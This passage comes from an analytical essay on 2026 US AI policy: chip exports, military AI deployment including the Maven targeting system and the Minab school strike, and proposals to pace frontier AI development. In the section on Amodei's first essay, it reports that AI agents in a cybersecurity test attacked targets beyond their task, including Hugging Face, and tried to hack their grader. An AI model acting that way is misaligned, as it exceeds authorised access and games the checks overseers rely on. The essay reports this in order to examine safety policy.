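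| Who uses the 20 exported units | Research in America | Research abroad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (no exports) | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Gulf hospitals and banks, with no AI research | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| An American AI company with a data centre in the Gulf, 30% for research | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Chinese laboratories, 60% for research | 24 | 12 | 36 |

A company whose research compute falls from 30 to 24 units slows down by 11 per cent under Gan's square-root formula. Exports therefore slow AI development in the Gulf hospital case, because they move chips from research to use. If an American company rents the Gulf data centre, only the location of the chips changes.

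The sale to China raises total research compute by a fifth, and AI would advance 9.5 per cent faster if everyone shared their results. But rival laboratories duplicate much of each other's work. If the Chinese laboratories only repeat what American ones have already done, the frontier moves 11 per cent more slowly while the laboratories behind it speed up. People who fear that AI will become dangerous too soon might prefer this outcome to no exports, but it is the worst outcome in the table for people who fear losing the lead.

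Exports speed AI up more clearly under either of two changes to the assumptions. First, frontier laboratories may outbid everyone else for the remaining chips. The 20 exported units then come from American banks and retailers, and the laboratories keep all 30 of their research units. Adding the Chinese laboratories' 12 brings the research total to 42. Second, America may be short of electricity. If its grid can power only 85 units, keeping all 100 at home leaves 15 unused and 25.5 for research. Sending 20 to an American company in the Gulf raises the research total to 30 and the pace of AI progress by about 8 per cent.

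#### Money for better chips

Exports also earn money that chip companies can spend on developing better chips, but the same exports can't easily both raise revenue and leave American laboratories short of chips. In a shortage, Nvidia can sell every chip it makes without Chinese buyers, so they add to its revenue only by pushing up the price. When Nvidia has chips to spare, a sale to China adds revenue without taking chips from other buyers.

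Sales to China have been small so far. Nvidia's came to $2.4 billion, about 2 per cent of its revenue for the quarter, which Xinhua reported as $115.8 billion. The 3.4 million chips that Nvidia and AMD wanted to sell would have brought in $85 billion at $25,000 each.

To guard against shortages, the January 2026 rule requires sellers to certify that exports to China won't delay American orders or take factory capacity from chips for American customers. This is hard for outsiders to check because the H200, though an older model, needs much the same factories and memory as newer chips.

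### What controls do to a rival

Export controls make Chinese AI research slower and more expensive, but it is unclear by how much. Egan cites research showing that better methods halve the compute needed to train a model of a given ability about every eight months. At that rate, a laboratory with a quarter of the leader's compute could match the leader's current model after two halvings, or 16 months. Distillation from the leader's model can shorten this greatly. DeepSeek's R1, which performed roughly as well as OpenAI's o1, was released a little more than four months after it.

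Gupta and Reddie note in *The LLM Mirage* (2026) that DeepSeek and Tencent trained leading models on chips that American rules allowed them to buy. They take this as a sign that limits on chips do not reliably limit what a rival can build. But it could equally show that the limits were too loose. DeepSeek's chief executive has said that the company's problem was the bans on advanced chips, never money.

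Export controls may affect deployment more than capability development. In *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, Heim expected Chinese models to catch up on capability tests while the United States kept a large lead in total compute. A country that far behind in compute can train an excellent model but can't run enough copies of it to transform its economy. It also has fewer chips for experiments, which slows its research.

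One objection to export controls is that they backfire by strengthening China's own chip industry. China has put close to $100 billion into a state semiconductor fund, and every American restriction gives Chinese companies another reason to buy from Huawei. Mowshowitz replies that the Chinese government was already pushing domestic chips as hard as it dared. That reply later gained some support in August 2025, when Chinese officials urged companies not to buy Nvidia's H20 chip after Washington had allowed its sale again. Money may not be the main obstacle for Chinese chipmakers, since CSIS judged in early 2025 that Huawei was at least one or two generations behind Nvidia, both in its chips and in its ability to make them.

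Export controls can also make the contest feel more like a race. When BIS (2026) announced the November 2026 rule, it called AI hardware "super intelligence" chips. A Chinese official who reads that the United States is withholding the means to superintelligence may well decide that China needs it sooner.

### Why safety advocates disagree

In a 2025 submission to the US government, Anthropic backed the Diffusion Framework as a way to preserve America's lead in compute. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also supports chip controls. These controls help Anthropic's business because it competes with Chinese laboratories for customers and with other buyers for chips.

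Mowshowitz would rather nobody built superintelligence soon, yet argues in the essay that the least the government can do is try to win. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected in a comment that this is the opposite of what would encourage international cooperation. He compared it to an old joke about an engineer on the guillotine who tells the executioner why the blade keeps sticking. Another commenter, orthonormal, replied that Mowshowitz was addressing people who already want to win, and has separate reasons for supporting controls.

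A third commenter, Thane Ruthenis, welcomed American mistakes that slow American AI companies down, including some that send chips abroad, where buyers would probably use them less dangerously. Ruthenis would rather have three more years before human-level AI than an American lead. This argument depends on China being a follower that has little wish to race unless American companies provoke it. Another commenter, sanxiyn, disputed that, pointing out that DeepSeek's founder had set out to overcome China's reluctance to innovate.

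Ruthenis took more seriously the counterargument that keeping chips in Western hands would make a later ban on dangerous AI research easier to enforce. Gan's model of such an agreement supports this argument, because shipping H200s to China, the follower, directly increases its compute and so leaves inspectors less time.

### Whether exports speed AI up

Officials promote exports to win market share, set standards and bind allies. None of these goals requires better models, so a trade official could want all three and be content with the present pace of AI development. The export policy is therefore weaker evidence of accelerationism in the strict sense than the plan's first part, which calls for the most powerful AI systems in the world.

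Exports are most likely to speed up capability development when the chips go to laboratories that do more research than the buyers they displace, or to places with spare electricity when America has none. On the evidence so far, the sales to China had little effect. If their share of chips matched their share of Nvidia's revenue, 2 per cent of chips went to China. Using the research shares in the table, that raises total research compute by 2 per cent, which would speed up capability development by about 1 per cent if laboratories shared their results. If they didn't, the American frontier would slow by about 1 per cent. The Emirati agreement could matter more because it is larger, but its effect depends on who rents the campus and whether the chips would have had power elsewhere.

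Many of the same sales would have happened without American promotion. The Gulf states wanted the chips before the exports programme existed, and in a shortage, other buyers would have taken any chips the Gulf states could not get.

Export controls count as an offset because they slow Chinese laboratories, but they can also speed up American ones. In the table, blocking the sale to China gives American companies another 20 units and raises their research compute from 24 units to 30, which makes their research 12 per cent faster. An accelerationist who cares only about how fast the frontier advances could therefore support the ban, while Nvidia opposes it because it wants to sell more chips to everyone.

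## Military use of AI

The American military uses versions of the same AI models that companies sell to banks and software firms. The US federal government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 argued that the armed forces must "aggressively adopt" AI to keep their lead over other countries. Critics mostly object that this effort is too hasty. It is less clear whether military adoption also makes AI models improve sooner.

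### What the Pentagon has ordered

The plan called for the Defense Department to list routine work that AI could automate, and to switch that work to AI permanently once the automation worked. It also called for regular comparisons of how much the department and rival countries' forces use AI, so that the department could adjust its efforts.

Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, went further in January 2026 in an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Defense Department. It was one of three memos on AI, data and innovation that the department issued on the same day, according to the law firm alert Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment means getting an AI system to do what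 people intend.)

The memo tells officials to arrange with suppliers for the military to get the newest models within 30 days of public release. It orders them to remove "blockers" in areas including testing, certification and data sharing, and sets up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not written into law. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI may lose funding. One project, GenAI.mil, is meant to give three million soldiers and civilian staff access to leading models.

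The main suppliers had signed contracts before the memo. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reported that the Pentagon had chosen Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI for contracts worth up to $200 million each. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reported that the companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting", and that these became the basis of the AI tools now on the military's classified networks.

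### The dispute over terms of use

Hegseth's memo also required AI contracts to permit "any lawful use". Anthropic refused because it did not want its models used in fully autonomous weapons, for which it considers AI too unreliable, or in mass surveillance of Americans, which it regards as a violation of fundamental rights. The Pentagon argued that such restrictions could compromise military operations. In March 2026 it designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which shut the company out of military contracts.

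The courts have disagreed about this. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. The judge struck down one designation and blocked an order barring military contractors from doing any business with the company. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a second designation, made under a different law, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The technology trade association CCIA complained in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling left contractors uncertain about what else might count as a risk.

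By then the military had largely replaced Anthropic's models. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, said on 10 September that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other suppliers (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael thought relying on one model had been a mistake in any case, because its maker might fall behind the frontier. The Pentagon had also asked OpenAI for a tool with "minimal refusal rates", according to *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026).

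Hegseth's demand was accelerationist under the loose definition, because it sought to remove a restraint, but not under the strict one. Neither side was arguing about how fast AI should improve, and a ban on using Claude in autonomous weapons does not delay the next version of Claude.

### Maven and the school in Minab

The Maven Smart System, made by the data-analysis company Palantir, combines satellite images, drone footage and intelligence reports, and uses AI models to help identify possible targets. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help.

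One of that day's strikes hit a girls' primary school in the southern city of Minab and killed 156 civilians, including 120 children, though other reports give slightly different numbers. O'Connor notes that press reports citing American officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. IBTimes UK's *Overreliance on Palantir AI System Contributed to US Strike* (2026) reports that officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation also mentioned rushed targeting. An earlier IBTimes UK article, *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026), also lists cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm.

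Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, believes a human made the final decision. Both could be true, since a person can approve a bad recommendation.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision in such strikes, but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in this one, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026). Both companies have a commercial interest in whether their products are found to be at fault.

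The Pentagon opened an inquiry in March and had not published its findings by 26 November. CNN found that the Pentagon had also delayed an intelligence review of the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much the software contributed.

The reported causes do point to a general problem with fast deployment. AI can speed up target selection without speeding up the checks on those targets. If a proper check takes an analyst two hours, checking 1,000 targets takes 2,000 hours, or one eight-hour shift for each of 250 analysts. Planners can do some of this checking before a war starts, but a military that selects targets faster while cutting the staff who prevent civilian harm will check each target less carefully. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators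 have very little time to review each target and that "mistakes will be made".

Such mistakes also happen without AI. In 1988 the crew of an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. Lewis thinks AI can speed up that kind of error, and that checking the results afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine decides.

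The Pentagon made Maven a permanent programme in March without waiting for its inquiry, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). The article criticises the lack of any rule requiring a pause and an independent audit after grave civilian harm. Central Command, which ran the campaign, later tightened its targeting procedures and began using more AI to verify intelligence (The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul*). This might help if AI catches outdated information that people miss. But *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation of Maven's early use in Somalia, found no evidence that the system had reduced civilian harm.

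Palantir has begun to stress civilian protection in its marketing, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026). Lewis said that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, and so don't get them.

### What the contracts are worth

Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million, about a seventh of the company's quarterly revenue when it signed. By the third quarter of 2026, the company was taking in $200 million every 26 hours.

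Suppose that OpenAI and Anthropic had each received the full $200 million in a single year and increased their research compute in proportion to the extra sales. By the method used earlier for civilian agencies, this would shorten Gan's 18-month stretch by less than a day. GenAI.mil could eventually bring in more revenue. If the Pentagon bought a premium seat at $100 a month for each of its three million staff, it would spend $3.6 billion a year, which would shorten the stretch by about six days.

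Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* reports that federal AI contracts grew significantly in 2026. But even if Anthropic's original contract had grown tenfold, to $2 billion, it would have equalled only about 11 days of the company's revenue.

Losing the Pentagon's favour may cost a company more than the contract was worth. Anthropic says its designation as a supply chain risk has cost it billions of dollars in business, which would be at least ten times the contract's maximum value. Anthropic is suing over the designation, so it has a reason to give a high figure. Customers who left probably took much of that business to other AI companies. If so, the designation affected which company could pay for research more than the overall pace of AI.

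In his memo, Hegseth also promises substantial spending on compute. But he plans to draw on the hundreds of billions of dollars that private investors are already putting into American AI, so much of this compute would exist without the military.

### Protection from regulation

Military use can also give a government a reason to protect an AI company from rules that would slow it down. The clearest example is a lawsuit over air pollution in Mississippi.

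xAI, now part of SpaceX, powers its Colossus 2 data centre with gas turbines in the town of Southaven. In April 2026 the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued the company for running at least 27 turbines without permits. Together they can generate at least 495 megawatts. Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, reported that the NAACP wants pollution controls and penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation.

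In June the U.S. Department of Justice's *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* asked the court to end the case permanently. The Pentagon's chief AI officer said in support that the military relied on a version of xAI's Grok model in Maven, including for targeting, and that Grok had features found in no other frontier model (Akram-Boshar, 2026, *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran*). The government called Grok's availability "a matter of paramount national security", according to the Mississippi Free Press' *Trump Administration Backs xAI in Southaven Air Pollution Lawsuit*. This claim is hard to reconcile with Michael's policy of using several suppliers so that the military doesn't depend on any one.

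The federal government had never before intervened in a citizens' lawsuit against a private company to argue that the court must dismiss it, according to Harvard EELP's *A Legal Challenge with Major Implications for Citizen Suits*. On 19 October the judge let the government join the NAACP's pollution suit against xAI but ruled that the government could not end the suit on its own authority (The Dispute Index's *Judge rejects DOJ's claimed power to end the NAACP's xAI pollution suit* (2026)). On 30 October the judge refused xAI's request to dismiss the suit. Neither ruling settled whether xAI must pay or change anything.

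Penalties alone would probably not slow xAI down. If the court counted each of the 27 turbines as one violation, a year of maximum penalties would come to about $1.2 billion, roughly what SpaceX charges Anthropic for one month of computing capacity. An order to switch the turbines off would matter more. Suppose the order lasted six months, xAI could not replace the lost power, and half of that power would have gone to research. xAI would then lose 1,485 megawatt-months of research compute. If the government's intervention had cut the chance of this loss from 20 to 10 per cent, the expected gain would have been about 149 megawatt-months, nearly three times the gain from the sales-tax waiver in the first section. These probabilities are invented, but the example illustrates how protecting one site could matter more than a $200 million contract.

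The AI Now Institute argues that this kind of protection is common. It says talk of an arms race with China brings AI companies government support and makes any call for accountability look like a threat to national security. The industry used this argument against a federal data-protection law and a package of antitrust reforms in 2022, though those laws might not have delayed any training run.

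### Rivals and secrecy

A rival might respond to American military AI by speeding up its own, and the Action Plan's regular comparisons with rivals encourage this. If the United States and China each try to stay ahead, every advance by one gives the other a reason to speed up. Hegseth's memo already calls the situation an "AI arms race".

A military AI contest between the United States and China would speed up adoption first. China could respond to Maven by putting existing Chinese models into its own command centres, which wouldn't improve the models themselves. The contest would also speed up capability development if the Chinese government gave its laboratories more chips and money for research. Fear of American military AI could plausibly lead the government to do so, but the Iran war hasn't yet provided evidence of this. Iran's ambassador to the United Nations condemned the use of AI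 as an instrument of aggression, which shows alarm but doesn't show that any country has changed its research budget.

Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the Pentagon is paying only to adapt existing models or also for research that improves the next ones. Biddle's outlet, The Intercept, had to sue to get more than 400 pages of documents about the four contracts, many of them heavily redacted. Only one of the contracts it obtained covers a company's work on classified networks. If a model behaved dangerously in a classified system, the public might not learn of it in time to demand restrictions. But secrecy can also slow development, because engineers without security clearance cannot study such failures and fix them.

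### Slow adoption and existing models

The Pentagon's defenders can point out that the military still adopts AI slowly. According to Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, Michael has said that it used too little AI in the past. One official told Vincent that they could do in 20 minutes with Claude at home what took four hours on government systems. GenAI.mil didn't let the official build AI agents or connect the models to an inbox.

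Military testing could slow adoption further. Hegseth's board cannot waive tests that Congress has required, and commanders may refuse to rely on a model that fails unpredictably. But slower military adoption does little to slow capability development, because the laboratories earn most of their money from other customers. If the Pentagon took a year longer to approve a model, the laboratory would still sell it to others and train the next one.

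The military also mostly uses what AI labs have already built. The version of Grok in Maven is derived from xAI's commercial models, and Hegseth's 30-day limit starts only when a company releases a model to the public. The limit gives suppliers an incentive to stay at the frontier, but commercial customers already pay them far more to do that.

Demands for reliability could affect research more than delays do. The Action Plan's research programme on understanding and controlling AI is partly meant for defence, because unpredictable models are hard to use where lives are at stake. Besides making AI safer, the programme could make AI agents dependable enough for companies to use in more of their own research, which would speed up development.

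### Recklessness and accelerationism

A military can deploy AI recklessly without making AI more capable. For example, an army that downloads a two-year-old model and lets it choose targets without testing it first could kill many people, but it would not bring any new model closer. Another army might spend $50 billion training a more powerful model, then test it for three years before using it. That army would deploy AI carefully but speed up capability development far more.

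Hegseth's memo is easier to criticise as reckless than as accelerationist. His willingness to deploy models with "imperfect alignment" is risky when those models help choose targets. The memo uses "accelerate" or a related word more than 20 times, but nearly always about how quickly the military adopts AI. Hegseth says the military must keep up with rapidly improving frontier models, but he does not ask the laboratories to improve them faster.

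### How far military demand speeds AI up

The stated aim of these policies is military superiority through faster decisions and more effective weapons. More capable models would help achieve it, but most of the orders are about using existing models.

Military demand could speed up capability development through sales, protection for AI companies and a rival's response. Sales are too small to matter much. Protection could matter more because it can preserve large amounts of compute, but the court in the Mississippi case refused to provide it. A rival's response could have the largest effect and is the hardest to estimate.

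Nearly all of the development would have happened anyway. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in the year it was excluded from military contracts, so it did not need the Pentagon's money to keep training models. xAI also installed its turbines before the Justice Department intervened, relying on a Mississippi regulator's view that mobile, temporary turbines needed no permits.

The most important offset would come in a major war. The Action Plan calls for agreements that give the military priority access to companies' compute in a national emergency. Suppose a company with 100 units of compute, 30 of them for research, had to hand over 10. Gan's formula implies that its research would slow by 18 per cent if all 10 came from research, but not at all if they came from the compute that serves customers. A government that wanted models to keep improving during the war would therefore have a reason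 to take the compute from customers.

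## The call by AI companies to pace the frontier

In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies asked the American government to help create ways to slow AI development. By the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed laws for that purpose and postponed training the company's next model. These proposals go further than the government's own programmes, which contain little that would slow capability development. However, the proposals come from companies that are raising and spending record sums to expand.

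### The employees' letter

The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) says that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". It warns of a real risk that AI capabilities would then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the results, so society might need "the option to buy time". But competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody has the technical and legal tools to slow the whole frontier at once. The letter asks the government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

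*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) gives the number of signatures on the first day, and the total later passed 1,300. Senior leaders also signed, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, and Amodei.

The letter's signatories asked only for the means to slow AI down, though ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) presented the letter as a request for the slowdown itself. A government could develop every tool they wanted without using any of them. Some signatories wanted more. Leo Gao of OpenAI added a personal comment describing "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and calling for coordination to slow it. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

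### Amodei's first essay

In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies should slow down. The first of his two reasons was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI.

The second was an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. METR investigated and found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Amodei stressed that they attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that graded them. They did little damage, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that was no better aligned could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of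 damage. He added that milder incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

On its own, the incident is a better argument for isolating agents during tests than for slowing AI down. It supports a slowdown only when combined with the first reason, because faster progress leaves less time to fix such faults before they become dangerous.

Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have used the time well. Studying alignment in that year's models would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models can act in the world and deceive people, so researchers can learn from them how such behaviour arises. He believes an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the risk.

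He proposed three steps, which need not happen in order:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company would give outside experts, such as METR's, the same kind of access as employees. They would check that the company kept its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". They would need the government's help, partly because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
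- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China, if each side could verify that the other complied.

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes the levels of global agreement that Amodei had in mind. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require tests before release, and a still harder one would set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Amodei compared this limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each country with a deterrent. The comparison is imperfect because satellites could count missile silos, but an inspector outside a data centre cannot tell whether it is serving customers or improving a model.

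### Proposed laws and voluntary steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for legislation. The first three would make companies easier to supervise. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory.

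The fourth principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. After developing a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait before using it to improve later models. Amodei suggested an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could lengthen. The fifth principle is pacing. The government would stop companies from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match.

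The waiting period and the thresholds would slow capability development directly, while the other three principles would slow it mainly when an assessment went badly. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block models that a company uses only internally, which a check before public release would not cover.

Anthropic has taken some steps without waiting for a law. It has begun working with embedded evaluators. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that, as an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using a model that advances the frontier to research better models. Anthropic also postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if necessary. *Anthropic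 delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance the frontier to work such as alignment.

### What the other leaders endorsed

Anthropic's rivals welcomed the first essay within days, as Murphy (2026) reported on 12 September in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*.

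Altman, who runs OpenAI, was more specific, calling embedded evaluators a "great idea" and saying OpenAI would have them too. ABC News reported that he also welcomed federal safety standards but saw no need to wait for a law or an exemption from competition law before acting. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026) reports that he accepted the shift towards safety would have a downside. He did not endorse a halt, and Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that he said pacing does not mean stopping innovation.

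Agreement on the details proved harder. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reported in October that Altman had described to employees three proposals under discussion in the industry. The article predicted that it would be difficult to get all the frontier developers to agree on one.

On 30 November, hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a different idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would need safeguards in place before each step up, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reported that Altman said the limits could rise as safety measures and human abilities improved.

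OpenAI's rule would limit how capable AI gets, but a company could obey it and still approach the limit at full speed. Amodei's waiting period would slow that approach. Altman and Brockman also wrote that it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI", so their proposal might change nothing until models come close to the first limit.

Musk agreed that AI development needs to slow down, a much vaguer commitment than letting evaluators in. Demis Hassabis, the former head of Google DeepMind, has said he would support managing the pace of AI, but that does not commit him to Amodei's three steps.

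All these companies have a commercial interest in the outcome. OpenAI's sales have grown more slowly than Anthropic's, so a slowdown could give it time to catch up. Musk's SpaceX both competes with Anthropic and rents computing capacity to Anthropic.

### How much time the measures would buy

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, instead measured the delay by how much later dangerous AI would arrive. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, whose scenario Gan used, and favours a much longer slowdown.

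The table lists each of Lifland's median estimates with the extra compute that would save the same amount of time on Gan's 18-month stretch, calculated with the square-root formula.

| Measure | Delay | Extra compute that would cancel it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week postponement | 2–3 days | 1–2% |
| 14-day wait after each new model | about 4 weeks | about 18% |
| 60–90-day wait after each new model | 3.5–5 months | 95–170% |

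The first delay is to the arrival of dangerous capabilities, and the other two are to the arrival of AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. Lifland's estimates are very uncertain, and the one for the postponement is probably a little low. The last row is based on the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

The postponement has little effect because Anthropic's researchers can still run experiments in the meantime. They will start the January run with better methods, and perhaps more chips, than they had in November. The company may still lose several weeks in its race with OpenAI.

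The waiting period works differently, because it interrupts recursive self-improvement. Suppose each new model would make research 25 per cent faster than the one before. If researchers have to use the old model for another 14 days, they do 14 days' worth of work in that time instead of what would have taken 17.5 days at the old speed. They need 2.8 days at the new speed to make up the difference. The loss is small, but it recurs with every model and adds up to four weeks after ten models.

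By these estimates, even the 14-day wait could roughly cancel the speedup from the American programme of data centres and electricity, estimated earlier at a little under one month. But only Anthropic has adopted the wait, which it calls an experiment. If its rivals did not follow, the frontier would slow down less than Anthropic did. A 60- to 90-day wait for every company would slow AI down much more than the American programme speeds it up.

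### Calling for pacing while expanding

Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which one company adopts a good safety practice and competition pushes others to copy it. He asks new recruits to tell the companies whose offers they declined that they chose Anthropic because of a particular practice. Once several recruits have done this, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

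Amodei admits that this strategy has a drawback. A company has more influence over others if it leads the industry, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". Its rivals copy its methods and release better models to win back customers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore draws others into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to the top, and that even its own safety standards are far too low. Amodei concedes in a footnote that good practices also spread from companies that are not leading, though less powerfully. If the difference is small, Anthropic does not need to lead the industry to spread good practices.

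Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November in the largest initial public offering on record, raising $81 billion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). That would pay for about four years of research and development at the early 2026 rate of spending. Its shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day Amodei announced the training delay, so investors apparently did not expect the delay to harm the business much.

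A company can consistently want a rule for everyone while declining to follow it alone. RogerDearnaley made this argument with rough numbers in a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). If things have an 80 per cent chance of going well when Anthropic develops advanced AI quickly, but only a 60 per cent chance when a less careful rival does, then Anthropic stopping alone would make the world less safe, although slowing everyone down would make it safer.

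This defence depends on Anthropic being more careful than its rivals, which it has a financial interest in believing. It also assumes that Anthropic joins the race without speeding it up. If Anthropic's lead makes every company hurry, Anthropic's own chance of success falls too, and below 60 per cent the calculation favours stopping.

Some kinds of expansion are compatible with pacing. Anthropic could build data centres to serve more customers while holding its research compute steady, which would expand deployment without directly speeding up capability development. Outsiders could check this if the company regularly published how it divides its compute, as it has proposed.

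The same information would help test another suspicion about the delay. In the comments on StanislavKrym's post, Archimedes wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. If so, the delay would not slow anything. Jacob Young replied that an employee would probably expose such a deception. Embedded evaluators could also check, if Anthropic let them publish their findings.

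### The Institute for Progress version

The Institute for Progress (IFP) turned the employees' request into a more specific plan, though it was not fully convinced by the letter. It found good evidence that AI companies are automating more of their research. For example, the length of the software tasks that AI can complete has doubled roughly every seven months. But in August 2026, Epoch AI's tests showed no recent acceleration in AI capabilities overall. METR's later findings at Anthropic weaken that reason for doubt, at least for well-specified tasks.

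IFP considered three main dangers of faster progress plausible but hard to measure. New abilities might help attackers before defenders could prepare, companies might lose control of their models, and one company might gain enormous power by keeping the best models for itself. IFP also feared that a frightened public would demand crude measures such as a ban on data centres.

Its plan has two stages. First, experts would identify which kinds of automated AI research carry severe risks and set a threshold for each. Second, if a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff from that research to wider use of AI or to work that makes further automation safer. Wider use means more capacity for customers and more applications such as AlphaFold. The safety work includes alignment research and better defences against cyberattacks and engineered viruses.

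Suppose a company has 100 units of compute and uses 60 for capability research, 35 for customers and 5 for safety research. After it crosses a threshold, it moves 20 units out of capability research, giving 10 to customers and 10 to safety. Capability research then runs 18 per cent slower under the square-root formula, while customers get 29 per cent more compute and safety research gets three times as much. A hospital might notice only that its AI tools had become cheaper and faster. The plan speeds up deployment and slows capability research, whereas a rule that delayed public releases but let companies continue their research would do the opposite.

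IFP does not expect pacing to make AI advance more slowly than it does today. It describes the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos as a sudden jump in AI models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, and imagines automated research producing such jumps every week or even every day. Preventing a daily jump would still allow much faster progress than today's. AI could therefore accelerate under this plan, but less than it would without it, so whether the plan counts as slowing AI down again depends on the baseline.

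#### What could defeat it

Growth in compute could undo the shift within months. If the government limits research to 40 per cent of a company's compute, and that compute doubles every six months, research will be back to 60 units after three and a half months. The customers who received the extra capacity will also have helped pay for the new chips. A limit on the amount of research compute would last longer than a limit on its share, but the company would object that it could not use its own chips as it wished.

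The categories are also hard to keep separate. An AI agent that does research is an existing model in use, so a company could try to count the agent's compute as deployment. The company could also rent spare chips to another AI company, which would count as a customer and might use them for research. Alignment research can make agents reliable enough to do more of the work of building the next model.

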